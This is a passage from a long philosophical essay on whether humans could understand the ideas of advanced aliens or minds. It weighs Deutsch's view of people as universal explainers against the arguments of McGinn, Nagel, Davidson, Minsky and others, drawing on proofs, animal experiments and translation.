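Real aliens, though, wouldn't have Merlin's unlimited computing power. Chess, for example, has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so perhaps nobody anywhere has worked out how a perfectly played game ends.

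### A proof too long to read

Mathematicians already have convincing proofs that they cannot read. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled a question about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, where the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The question was whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. They found that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

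There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers with two colours. The researchers used symmetry and other shortcuts to reduce the problem to about a trillion cases, and 800 processors worked through them in two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and another program checked it.

A person reading a thousand characters a minute without breaks would need about 380,000 years to read that much text. A mind ten thousand times faster would need 38 years, and one a million times faster would need four or five months. Even then, it might not find out why 7,825 is the limit, because the proof consists mostly of cases that didn't work.

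Perhaps there is a short reason that nobody has found yet. Aliens who knew it would be ahead of us, but they could probably teach it to us. Or perhaps there is no reason beyond the trillion cases, and aliens can't explain the result either. A third possibility, which is awkward for Deutsch, is that there is a reason, but it makes sense only to a mind that can consider a million things at once.

People can trust such a proof without anyone reading it. Aaronson describes a theorem that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a checker can become confident of it by looking at only 10 or 20 suitably chosen random bits. He also cites Deutsch's view that proofs are physical processes, so our confidence in them depends on our beliefs about physics. This dependence is clear with a 200-terabyte proof, because anyone who accepts the result is trusting computers. But Deutsch would still want to know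 why the result is true.

### Could we enlarge ourselves?

Deutsch argues that if other minds are faster or have larger memories, people can have the same speed and memory, if necessary through brain implants. Harris worried that artificial minds a million times faster than ours would get through 20,000 years of thinking every week. Deutsch replied that before they had done 20,000 years of thinking they would have done one year, and at that point they would want to take us along. He said the technology that made them faster could also be added to our brains. Harris asked what would happen if fast minds were easier to build than brain implants, which Deutsch thought a bit implausible.

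His reply is more convincing for machines that grow up in our culture than for aliens. Aliens might already be a million years ahead of us when we met them, in which case there would never have been a time when they were only one year ahead and had a reason to wait for us.

It is harder to say what kind of memory we would have to add. Notebooks and disks provide more storage, but someone with a huge library can still hold only about four items in working memory. Nobody knows how to make room for a million more, or whether a person could use that room without thinking in a new way. Deutsch could say that the person's program hadn't changed if the brain only held more items. But if it also needed new methods for combining them, the operation would be more like his imaginary surgery on a chimpanzee.

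Suppose the operation works, and a woman who can now hold a million items in mind comes to understand an alien theory. Her brother, who hasn't had the operation, asks her to explain it. She might be able to break it into steps that he can follow, in which case the implant has only saved her time. But there might be too many steps for one lifetime. Or he might follow every step and still not understand the theory, because that requires seeing how a million parts fit together and he can only consider four at a time. She could convince him of some of the theory's mathematical consequences by letting him question her, as Arthur questions Merlin, but that wouldn't give him an understanding of the theory.

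Her brother could have the operation too, so Deutsch can say that the theory is within his reach. But this doesn't contradict Yampolskiy, whose claim is about "unaugmented humans", and it doesn't help the brother unless he has the operation. Deutsch could compare him to the kindergarten child who later understood group theory and was the same kind of being throughout. That is a good reason to call the woman and her brother the same kind of being, but it concerns what he could become rather than what he can understand now.

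In Bostrom's terms, Deutsch would then be right about the indirect reach of people and aliens, and Rees could be right that aliens have a greater direct reach. We could learn whatever they could divide into few enough small steps, and perhaps enlarge our minds to learn the rest. Even without implants, we would be in a much better position than a chimpanzee, which can't question a physicist to find out whether she is lying.

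## Are there ideas that human brains cannot grasp?

More time and memory would help someone who is too slow to follow a theory, but they might not help someone whose mind can't form the right ideas. The linguist Noam Chomsky thinks all humans are in this position with some questions. In *Reflections on Language* (1975) he distinguished *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve, from *mysteries*, which they aren't. He has often used the example of a rat, which can learn complicated mazes but can't learn to turn right at every prime-numbered junction, however much it practises, because it can't form the concept of a prime number.

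Chomsky's reasons come from his work on language. Children hear a small and untidy sample of sentences, yet learn much the same grammar as their neighbours. He concluded that they are born ready to consider only a few of the grammars that fit the sample. He thinks scientists are in a similar position, because any body of evidence fits countless theories, yet they often agree on one. If we are able to think of only certain theories, that would explain how we find good ones. It would also mean that some true theories may never occur to us.

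This is a better argument than pointing out that brains are small. It also fits the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that a learner has to favour some ideas to learn anything. But favouring some ideas doesn't make the others unreachable. For example, a linguist could slowly work out, as a puzzle, a grammar that no child would pick up.

Fodor gave a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called a mind *epistemically bounded* if its structure prevents it from grasping some truths. He argued that every finite mind has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so there must be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Boudry, Vlerick and Edis point out in *The end of science?* (2020) that this would be true of any mind, whether or not it evolved. It would therefore be true of aliens too, and it gives no reason to think their minds are less limited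 than ours. Fodor also infers too quickly that a mind with a built-in structure is more limited than other minds. Turing's universal machine has a fixed and very simple structure, yet it can compute anything that any other Turing machine can.

### Bats and sea slugs

Nagel approached the question through experience in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). Bats find insects by making high-pitched cries and listening for the echoes. Zoologists can explain this in detail. They know, for example, that an echo from a moth 1.7 metres away returns in about a hundredth of a second. But Nagel argued that someone who knew all of this still wouldn't know what it is like to be a bat. They could imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but they would only be imagining what it would be like for them to behave like a bat.

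Nagel then imagined Martians who are equally unable to conceive of human experience. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing it is like to be human, because we know that there is something it is like. He thought we should likewise allow that other creatures may have experiences we cannot conceive of. He concluded that some facts may be beyond human concepts even if our species lasts for ever.

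Deutsch could accept much of this. Humans and bats could have completely different experiences while human scientists explained everything a bat does. Two civilisations could agree about the physics of sonar even if only one of them knew what it felt like to use it. The bat's experience would be a problem for his view only if some explanation required a concept that we could not get without having that experience.

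In "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982), the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined intelligent sea slugs whose surroundings on the ocean floor have given them a very restricted idea of the world. Their science works well within those limits. Some slug philosophers believe that slug concepts, or others much like them, are enough to describe everything. When other slugs suspect that something is missing, these philosophers correctly reply that nobody has explained how the missing part would fit into slug science. Jackson suggested that there could be beings whose understanding exceeds ours as ours exceeds the slugs'.

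The example is useful because the slugs, unlike Rees's chimpanzee, have a successful science. Neither that success nor their inability to describe what they are missing shows that they can understand everything. But Jackson stipulated that the slugs have a restricted view, and he didn't explain why intelligent slugs with a working science couldn't extend that view by building instruments, as people did when they discovered radio waves.

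### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn went further than the others by naming a particular theory that he thinks we can't reach. Consciousness depends on the brain, but nobody understands how. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), argues that nobody ever will:

1. The brain has some natural property, P, that explains consciousness.
2. We can't find P by examining our own experiences, because introspection doesn't reveal how they depend on the brain.
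3. We can't see P in the brain either. Our senses show us things arranged in space, and no arrangement we can imagine seeing would remove the mystery.
4. We can't infer P from what we see, because physical observations call only for physical explanations. Consciousness isn't among those observations, so explaining them will never require P.
5. So our minds are closed to P.

McGinn adds an argument based on Nagel's bat. A full theory of how brains produce experience would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experience. To understand it, we would need a concept of what the bat feels, and we can't form one. He writes that even if we solved the problem for ourselves, "we could not solve it for bats and Martians."

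McGinn says that our descendants would still be stumped however large their frontal lobes became, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. If he is right, this is the kind of limit Deutsch asks his opponents to identify, because Deutsch's usual remedy of adding speed and memory wouldn't overcome it.

But the fourth step is doubtful. Scientists who study consciousness ask people what they experience and compare the answers with what the brain is doing, so consciousness is part of what they are trying to explain. McGinn also describes a prediction much like his own. In the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke believed that our senses would keep us from ever having a true science of matter, and McGinn accepts that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

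McGinn is also unsure whether any other kind of mind could solve the problem. A problem is *relatively* closed if some other kind of mind could solve it, and *absolutely* closed if none could. He thinks a mind might find P if it could think about brains as we think about numbers, without relying on perception, and he suggests that God's mind might be like this. But he says he wouldn't be surprised if the problem were absolutely closed. In that case, an alien civilisation couldn't solve it either.

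Fodor's review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, *Too hard for our kind of mind*, gives two possible reasons why we might be unable to grasp an idea: we aren't smart enough, or we are smart in the wrong way. Fodor thought these might be the same. Deutsch considers them very different because he thinks people can make up for a lack of capacity, while a mind that was smart in the wrong way might need a different program.

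### What evolution leads us to expect

Much of this pessimism rests on the argument that human brains evolved for other purposes. The psychologist Steven Pinker added in 1997 that natural selection is economical, so we shouldn't expect it to have given us more brainpower than we needed.

Horgan argued in Scientific American that Rees's comparison with chimpanzees was more scientific than Deutsch's view because, according to science, natural selection designed us to reproduce, not "for understanding black holes or protein-folding". He thought Deutsch was irrational to deny this, although Deutsch had accused Rees of returning to the supernatural.

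The argument gives us a reason not to assume that we can understand everything, but it doesn't show that we can't. We didn't evolve to read either, since writing is only about five thousand years old, but most children can learn to do it. An ability can be useful far outside the conditions that produced it, and Deutsch says this happened with explanation.

Nicholas Rescher, quoted by Boudry and colleagues, argues that a world in which intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible. Large brains use a lot of energy, so our ancestors wouldn't have evolved them unless thinking about the world helped them survive and reproduce. But this supports only the claim that we can understand the parts of the world our ancestors dealt with. It doesn't guarantee that we can understand the inside of an atom.

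Horgan thinks physics has already reached a cognitive limit in quantum mechanics. He says physicists accept the theory because it works, although most can't make sense of it. Deutsch says it does make sense if there are many universes. Horgan replies that almost no other physicists find this view compelling, and asks whether something can be an explanation if hardly anyone is convinced by it.

This exaggerates how isolated Deutsch is. In a survey of more than 1,100 researchers that *Nature* published in 2025, about 15 per cent favoured the many-worlds interpretation. An explanation can also be right even if most people reject it, as most geologists once rejected the idea that continents move. Still, no interpretation had majority support in the survey, about a century after physicists developed the theory. So quantum mechanics is a weak example for Deutsch to use of a theory that people fully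 understand, although this disagreement doesn't show that they never will understand it.

### Questions without answers

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was not impressed by comparisons with animals. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), his review of McGinn's book, he pointed out that monkeys can't understand questions about electrons any more than they can understand the answers: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." But we are baffled by consciousness, and McGinn explains very clearly what baffles us. Dennett asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand the answer.

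McGinn does imagine a mind that can only form ideas by copying its perceptions, as the philosopher David Hume thought ours did. It could never conceive of atoms, but it might watch iron rust and feel that something needed explaining. McGinn adds that children are often in this position for a while. But children grow out of it, and nobody has found a mind like the imaginary one. Dennett's request is also hard to meet because humans are the only creatures we know that ask such questions. Many individuals understand a question but never understand its answer. A twelve-year-old can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no cube is the sum of two smaller cubes and that the same holds for every higher power. But Andrew Wiles's proof is over a hundred pages long, and most adults couldn't follow its first page.

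Dennett also argued from language. Chomsky and Fodor had both stressed that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, so he asked why we couldn't understand the ones that state the solution to the problem of consciousness. But knowing a sentence's grammar isn't enough to understand it. Someone who has never studied physics can see that "fermions have half-integer spin" is correct English and still learn nothing from it. The solution might also need words for concepts that no English speaker has.

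Dennett was more convincing when he argued, like Deutsch, that pencils and other tools extend what a brain can do. He accused McGinn of declaring a limit without looking at the new concepts that computers had made available, such as the levels of software that connect a computer's circuits with what it does. Dennett thought these were just the sort of intermediate concepts McGinn had said we would need and probably couldn't invent.

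But Dennett agreed with McGinn that there could in principle be things that humans could never understand. His point about monkeys also applies only to questions we can ask. If there are questions we couldn't think of, they wouldn't baffle us, just as electrons don't baffle monkeys.

### Do we have to picture what we explain?

We can sometimes reason accurately about things we can't imagine. A *tesseract* is the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, and no one can picture it in the way they picture a cube. But anyone can work out how many corners it has. Imagine sliding a cube in a new direction, at right angles to all its edges. The tesseract contains the cube at the start of the slide, the cube at the end, and everything that the cube passes through in between. Each corner traces out an edge, each edge traces out a square face, and each face traces out a cube:

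- corners: 8 + 8 = 16
- edges: 12 + 12 + 8 = 32
- faces: 6 + 6 + 12 = 24
- cubes: 1 + 1 + 6 = 8

Boudry and colleagues use the tesseract to separate two kinds of limit. *Representational closure* means that people could never produce a true theory of something. *Imaginative closure* means that they could never grasp the theory intuitively, even if they had it. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry had already accused McGinn of confusing the two. McGinn describes how our heads spin when we think about consciousness, which is evidence about our intuitions, and then concludes that the correct theory is out of reach. Yet he accepts that physicists have found true theories that are just as strange.

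The accusation is partly fair, because McGinn relies heavily on how baffling the problem feels. But his claim that we couldn't infer P from observations is about how people form theories, so it needs a separate answer.

Boudry and colleagues think that even our intuitions can improve. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, for example, seems less strange to someone who knows about waves. A very short burst of sound has no definite pitch, because a sound needs time to go through enough vibrations. Similarly, the more closely a wave is confined in space, the less definite its wavelength is. If Δ*x* is the spread in a wave's position, and Δ*k* is the spread in *k*, which measures how tightly packed its crests are, then for any wave

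Δ*x* Δ*k* ≥ ½.

Quantum theory adds that a particle's momentum *p* equals ħ*k*, where ħ is a constant of nature. Multiplying both sides by ħ gives Heisenberg's principle:

Δ*x* Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2.

People can also build one comparison on another. Isaac Newton explained how a planet could orbit the sun by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain so fast that it kept falling around the Earth. Ernest Rutherford later used the solar system as a model of the atom. The model is wrong in important ways, but students still use it as a step towards a better one.

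The paper also imagines alien anthropologists who visited Earth about 40,000 years ago. They might have reported that human brains had evolved among medium-sized, slow-moving objects and would never understand curved space-time or quantum theory. Humans now understand both, though our biology has hardly changed since then. So even if the visitors had studied our brains carefully, they might not have been able to predict what we would one day understand.

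This is encouraging for Deutsch, but if people had a true theory that nobody grasped, they would avoid representational closure and still lack the understanding he cares about. Vlerick and Boudry say that real representational understanding requires a connected set of ideas that fits the facts. That is closer to an explanation, but on their account it needn't make intuitive sense to anyone. They also say in a note that they have refuted only McGinn's argument and haven't shown that our minds are open to everything. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) similarly accepts that biology constrains science but thinks people are wrong to infer from this that we are closed to parts of the world.

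Boudry and colleagues expect any limit on human understanding to be gradual. Each scientific advance may take more effort than the last, without progress ever stopping completely. They also count what a community understands as human understanding, since probably no single physicist understands everything that went into discovering the Higgs boson. We are therefore unlikely ever to reach a theory that is plainly beyond us. But a civilisation that found science easier could still be so far ahead that we would never catch up.

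### What we can't even imagine

The physicist David Wolpert, who helped prove the no-free-lunch theorem, is more interested in the questions we can't ask. The Santa Fe Institute, where he works, quotes him as saying that his dog can fetch a ball but presumably can't imagine that its food comes in a can made from processed rocks. Dennett's reply about the monkey doesn't apply here, because Wolpert worries that we might be in the dog's position without noticing.

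Wolpert (2022) doubts that language and mathematics free us from this position. He considers language perhaps the most important tool people have made for thinking, but calls it "horribly limited". We ultimately express our mathematics in language too, so he asks whether mathematics might be equally limited. If it is, the success of mathematical physics may only show that we are good at studying the parts of the world that suit our mathematics.

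Language can't express everything, because in any language with only finite sentences, there are numbers that no sentence describes. We could list all the sentences, starting with the shortest, but the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every infinite decimal. The same limit would apply to aliens unless their language were very different from ours, perhaps with infinitely long sentences.

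Wolpert suggests that we might get past our limits by meeting an alien intelligence, or by building a "hyper-computer" that could investigate what we can't comprehend. If aliens could explain their ideas to us, we would be less limited than he feared. If they couldn't, we might at least find out that we were missing something, which a dog never does with the can.

He asks more questions in his essay than he answers, and nobody could give an example of what he has in mind. That makes his suggestion hard to criticise, which Deutsch would count against it. But we can't use the history of science to rule it out or to answer LeCun's similar point about problems we can't imagine.

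### Is there one threshold between animals and people?

Deutsch's view implies that animals and people differ fundamentally, while Rees's comparison holds only if they differ in degree. Experiments can test some of this, but only with simple tasks.

In a study published in 2007, Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a suitable tool. The chimpanzees and the children each got roughly 70 per cent of these right. Other tests were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching. The children got about 74 per cent of these right, and the apes about a third. In one social test, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a reward inside. The children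 generally copied her, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it.

These results are hard to explain if apes simply have less general intelligence than small children. They fit Deutsch's idea that human thinking began with learning from other people. In his conversation with Deutsch, published by Walker, Pinker similarly said that children learn to talk by working out why people make the noises they do, and he agreed with Deutsch that they are forming explanations. But the comparison between apes and children may not have been fair. David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins have argued that in studies like this, the apes have had very different lives from the children, and only the children are tested by their own species.

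An earlier experiment complicates Deutsch's account of copying. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included an unnecessary step, pushing a stick into a hole in the top. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied this step. When it was transparent, they could see that the stick only hit a barrier, and they mostly left the step out, as if they understood which actions mattered. The children copied the step in both cases, perhaps because they guessed that the adult had a reason for it, as Deutsch would expect.

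Other researchers have looked for *recursion*, putting a structure inside another of the same kind, as in "the rat the cat chased ran away". Many linguists have considered this ability uniquely human. Stephen Ferrigno and his colleagues (2020) used a touchscreen to train people and monkeys to touch brackets in a nested order, such as { ( ) }. They then offered pairs of brackets that had never appeared together. The participants included 50 American children aged three to five, adults from the United States and the Tsimane' people of the Bolivian Amazon, and three rhesus monkeys. All the human groups tended to nest the new pairs without further help, but the monkeys did so only after extra training. In 2022 Diana Liao and her colleagues reported that two crows did about as well as the children.

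This may not mean that the animals understood nesting. In 2012 Arnaud Rey, Pierre Perruchet and Joël Fagot found that baboons trained only to match pairs of shapes often chose them in nested order. The baboons may have completed the most recent pair first because it was freshest in their memory.

Even if the animals understood nesting, the experiments involved only a few brackets at a time. An animal could master every pattern up to some size and fail beyond it, while universality requires a method that works at any size. So animals may share some human abilities without having crossed Deutsch's threshold. The experiments also can't show whether there is another threshold above ours, since nobody has tested a species that might have crossed it.

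### Do people differ in what they can understand?

If all people are universal explainers, there should be no explanation that some healthy people can understand and others never could. Deutsch thinks that differences in intelligence are differences in knowledge. In the interview with Harris, he called IQ "just knowledge of a certain type" and said creativity mattered more.

Harris asked Deutsch to imagine that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ over 100, and that all the survivors' descendants had IQs of 100. He said there would be no internet and probably no theory of computation, so humanity would be shut out of a whole field of knowledge and never find out that computers are universal. Deutsch didn't believe that the next generation would have no IQs over 100, because that would depend on culture. He added that something like this had already happened, since people were capable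 of science for most of human history but their cultures prevented it.

Even someone who thinks IQ is largely genetic should doubt Harris's premise. In a normal population, people who score below 100 average about 88. If their children inherited half of that 12-point gap, they would average about 94, and roughly a third would score above 100. But Harris said he wasn't trying to be realistic and only wanted Deutsch to imagine billions of people who couldn't begin to understand Turing. Deutsch thinks the wrong culture could cause this, though the wrong genes alone couldn't.

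Research on twins seems to count against him here. *Heritability* is the share of the differences in a trait among a group of people that goes with differences in their genes. Pinker explained to Deutsch that researchers estimate it by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, studying identical twins who grew up apart, comparing adopted with biological siblings, and looking for links between traits and particular genes. He said nearly every psychological trait they have measured is surprisingly heritable. In 1990 Thomas Bouchard and his colleagues, who had examined more than a hundred sets of twins and triplets raised apart, estimated that about 70 per cent of the variation in IQ was associated with genes.

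When Walker asked whether this limits universal explainers, Deutsch answered, "It would if it was true." He said that where you live is statistically heritable, although no gene specifies your address. Genes might also affect behaviour indirectly. For example, good-looking people are treated differently, and identical twins look alike even if they grow up apart. Pinker agreed that a heritability figure doesn't show how genes have their effect. Genes may act partly through the surroundings people choose, since people with a talent for learning may spend more time in libraries. He thought this might be why the heritability of intelligence rises with age.

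Deutsch's main objection was that the debate about genes and environment leaves out creativity. His example was the tennis player Michael Chang, who was about five foot nine and competed against much taller men. Deutsch imagined that Chang had thought harder about tennis as a boy because he was short. In that case, his genes would have helped him succeed by making the game harder for him.

Pinker mentioned that on many traits, identical twins who grow up together have a correlation of only about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. They share their genes, their parents and the books in their home, so something else must make them different. Deutsch would call it creativity. Pinker thought it could also be chance, since genes can't specify every connection in a growing brain. They agreed that two people might respond differently even to identical experiences, but the twin studies can't show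 whether the cause is creativity or chance.

The evidence makes it hard to believe that genes have little to do with IQ. But it doesn't contradict the claim that people are universal, since minds that can understand the same ideas can still differ in speed. Heritability also doesn't limit what a group can achieve. Height is highly heritable, yet better food and health made people in many countries several centimetres taller during the twentieth century. Average IQ scores also rose by about three points a decade in many countries, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

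Intellectual disability is a harder case for Deutsch. Down syndrome comes from an extra copy of chromosome 21 and usually makes learning more difficult, even with good teaching. Some people with other genetic conditions never learn to speak. Deutsch could say, as he does of the chimpanzee, that a change to their brains might one day remove the obstacle, but then he would have to accept that inherited hardware, as well as knowledge and culture, can determine which explanations a person can reach without such a change.

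## Could an alien language or science be impossible to translate?

As far as anyone knows, wherever outsiders have settled among the speakers of a living language and tried to learn it, at least one has succeeded. But those speakers and learners all had human brains, bodies and childhoods, so we can infer little about aliens from their success. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can make no sense of the idea of a wholly untranslatable language, whoever speaks it.

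A *conceptual scheme* is the system of concepts through which a mind or a language sorts the world. Davidson assumed that speakers of two languages share a scheme if someone could translate each language into the other. On this view, aliens would have a completely different scheme only if nobody could translate any significant part of their language into ours.

### Would we know that it was a language?

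Davidson suggested that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. Suppose astronauts find creatures that hum at each other. If a certain hum makes the others run for cover, the astronauts might guess that it means danger, which would be the start of a translation. If they can't interpret a single hum after a century of trying, they may have no more reason to call the humming a language than to call a cat's purring one.

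He believed this but found it unsatisfactory as it stood, because it comes close to making "translatable by us" part of the definition of a language. He wanted to reach it by argument:

1. An untranslatable language would still have to be about the world, so we need to say what connects the two. People usually say that a conceptual scheme either organises the world or fits it.
2. We can only organise something that has parts. A person can organise the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself. If an alien language organises the world, it must sort things that we can pick out too, and a translator can begin with those.
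3. A theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory. So an alien scheme that fits the world would be "largely true but not translatable".
4. We don't understand truth in a language apart from translation. To explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true, we say that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is our translation of it.
5. So we have no clear idea of a language that is largely true but untranslatable.

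Davidson's claim about truth is the easiest to doubt. Someone who knows no Hungarian can suppose that a Hungarian encyclopedia is mostly true without translating any of it. Other people can translate it, but the person who calls it true doesn't mean that it can be translated.

We could also have evidence of a language without being able to translate it. Suppose one creature hums for an hour, and another hears it from across a valley and then builds an engine of a kind it has never seen. The humming almost certainly contained instructions, even if we couldn't interpret any of them. We can conclude that one creature was telling the other about the engine without knowing their precise beliefs. This holds even if, as Davidson thought, we can't credit a speaker with a belief as precise as "perseverance keeps honour bright" unless we can translate their words.

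The ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* (1961) is less of a problem for Davidson. It covers a planet and steadies the planet's orbit around two suns, and scientists study it for generations without ever conversing with it. Davidson could accept that the ocean is intelligent in a way we can't interpret, because controlling an orbit isn't a use of language. Simons (2021), in *A Philosophy of First Contact*, connects Lem's fiction with what he calls the "myth of cognitive universality".

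Davidson also considered a language that we could translate only through another. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson replied that if the Saturnians told us they were translating Plutonian, we would have to wonder whether we had understood them correctly. That doubt would be sensible after one strange remark, but less so if we had traded with the Saturnians for fifty years and found our translations reliable on every other subject.

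### When only part of a language is out of reach

We might well be able to translate only part of an advanced civilisation's language. For example, we might understand what its members said about food, weather and tools, but not their physics. Davidson agreed that we can make sense of such partial failures when translation generally succeeds.

He explained the general method with an example about boats. You see a ketch sail past, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but the smaller mast is in a different position on each. Your friend may have misjudged where the mast is, or may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, you will probably decide that your friend uses the word differently.

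A translator of an unknown language has to work out beliefs and meanings together in this way. Davidson argued that the translator can begin only by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, a policy he called charity. When a disagreement remains, no evidence can force the translator to attribute it to different concepts rather than different beliefs. He concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts or beliefs *radically* different from ours.

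Davidson's argument supports Deutsch less than it might seem to. Davidson thought that if we can't make sense of the claim that speakers have different schemes, we can't make sense of the claim that they all share one either. He also chose not to discuss cases where translation works in only one direction. Aliens might be able to put everything we say into their language and still have a great deal that they couldn't put into ours.

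### People who never pass the age of nine

Nagel made this kind of case central to his reply in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He accused Davidson of a form of idealism for seeming to make reality depend on what people like us can think. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* presents Nagel as attacking the thesis that, necessarily, if something exists, someone who counts as one of "us" could conceive that it exists. Being one of "us" means having mental abilities not much better or worse than Nagel's. The philosopher T. R. Edward points out that Nagel does not include people with a permanent mental age of nine.

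Nagel imagined a whole species of such people. They could have a language, and we could translate it into part of ours, but they could never understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. A philosopher of that species who reasoned like Davidson would conclude that nobody could have concepts the species was unable to grasp, and would be wrong, because we have such concepts.

Nagel then supposed that no human had ever existed. General relativity would still be true, and the nine-year-olds would still be unable to conceive of it. So there may be truths we can't conceive of, whether or not some higher being knows them.

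This is a convincing reply to anyone who infers that an alien concept couldn't exist because we couldn't recognise it. It is less effective against Deutsch. Real nine-year-olds grow up, and he would say that a nine-year-old with unlimited time would go on learning. Nagel simply stipulates a species that can explain some things and never others, but Deutsch doubts that such a species could exist. The example does show that Deutsch can't substitute Davidson's argument for his own, because the nine-year-olds could use Davidson's argument too and would reach a false conclusion.

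### What Wittgenstein's lion shows

People often cite Ludwig Wittgenstein in this debate for his remark in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that "if a lion could talk, we could not understand him". He gave no argument for it. Shortly before the remark, he wrote that a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions might master the language and still not understand the people.

We may be able to translate what Wittgenstein's lion says and still not understand it. *If an alien could talk could we understand it* interprets Wittgenstein as saying that speakers must share experiences and points of view to mean the same things, so a lion that didn't share ours couldn't mean what we mean even if it used English words. Suppose a lion that had killed a man told his widow that he was well worth the chase. She would know what each word meant in English, but not whether the lion was apologising,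 boasting or making conversation.

The remark doesn't imply that the lion is more intelligent than we are or has concepts we could never learn. It also doesn't seem true of everything a lion might say. Zoologists know a good deal about how lions live, so they should soon be able to understand "I'm hungry". Wittgenstein's point matters most for jokes, rituals and friendship, which depend on a shared way of life much more than an alien chemistry lesson would.

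### Would aliens find the same ideas?

Many scientists therefore expect science and mathematics to be the easiest subjects to discuss with aliens. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, predicted in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that we could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. He had two reasons for this prediction.

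Minsky called one of them *economics*. Every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, and to manage them it needs some idea of things and goals. He gave the example of a scene with 50 features, which can be grouped in about a quadrillion ways. A mind that didn't sort features into objects would hardly ever see the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from experience.

His other reason was *sparseness*. He argued that some ideas have no close alternatives that are nearly as simple, so almost any search for useful ideas will find them. He had found an example when he tried to explore all possible computer programs in order, starting with the simplest Turing machines. He didn't get far, because the number of machines grows so quickly with the number of settings. In one standard format with two symbols, there are 20,736 machines with two settings, about 17 million with three and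 25.6 billion with four.

With his student Daniel Bobrow, Minsky examined the first few thousand machines. Some stopped at once, many erased their input, and most repeated the same steps endlessly. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by making a string of symbols one longer, then one longer again, and so on. Minsky thought that a machine that did something similar but not identical to counting would have to be much more complicated, so an evolving mind would almost certainly find ordinary counting first.

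Minsky also tried changing arithmetic. Suppose 139 and 145 are the same number. Then 6 must equal zero, and 4 + 5 must equal 3. Such systems have uses in mathematics, but a shepherd who used this one couldn't tell six sheep from none. He thought people can agree so perfectly about arithmetic because a small change to one number alters the whole system.

As a schoolboy, Minsky spent days trying to invent numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus, and he concluded that no such arithmetic exists. But one does exist if a number can combine several signs. The three signs are directions at 120 degrees to each other, so that one step in each leads back to the start, and multiplying two numbers adds their angles. The result is the complex numbers. This supports Minsky's general point rather well, because someone trying to invent a new kind of number arrives at one that mathematicians already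 know.

Minsky extended the argument to grammar. He thought nouns and verbs reflect a need to represent objects and changes, and that clauses let us treat one thought as part of another. A critic might imagine aliens who see only a continuous flow, like the people in Jorge Luis Borges's story "Tlön, Uqbar, Orbis Tertius" (1940). Some of them have no nouns, and instead of saying that the moon rose they say something like "upward, behind the onstreaming, it mooned". But Borges explained this in Spanish, so a language can have a very strange grammar and still be translated.

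The search through Turing machines is suggestive, but "simplest" depends on how we write the machines down, so aliens with a different notation could discover other ideas before counting. The invariance theorem limits the effect of notation on the length of the shortest program to a fixed amount, but that amount may be larger than the simplest programs themselves. Quantum theory is also far more complicated than counting, and Minsky admitted that sparseness must eventually fail, because complicated things can vary in many ways.

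Bodies might affect which ideas come easily. Leonardo's book review *Extraterrestrial Languages* contrasts Minsky with the computer scientist Michael Arbib, who imagined an eight-armed alien called an octoplus and considered how its body would affect its symbols. Minsky's economics argument still applies to an octoplus, which would have to manage its time and probably count, though its priorities might be quite different.

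Minsky called his arguments "very weak". He thought they might hold only for the early stages of a mind's evolution, when survival and control of the physical world still matter. If aliens had developed far beyond us, communication might not be feasible, although he hoped we could still discuss how they kept account of time and space. His optimism therefore may not extend to the civilisations that interest Rees.

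### Would they ask the same questions?

Rescher, who argued that a world where intelligent creatures evolve must be intelligible to them, was much less hopeful about alien science. His *Extraterrestrial Science* treats science as an interaction between nature and the beings who investigate it. Even if nature is the same everywhere, their science depends partly on their bodies, societies and interests, and some intelligent beings may never develop any. Whiteson and Warner, in *What If Aliens Don’t Actually Do Science?*, similarly wonder whether technologically advanced aliens would have any scientists.

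Different senses could lead to different starting points. In Scientific American's *What Linguistics Can Tell Us about Talking to Aliens*, the linguist Sheri Wells-Jensen discusses the common mistake of assuming that aliens would have the senses most of us use every day. A species that lived in dark water and felt electric fields might study electricity before it knew that stars existed.

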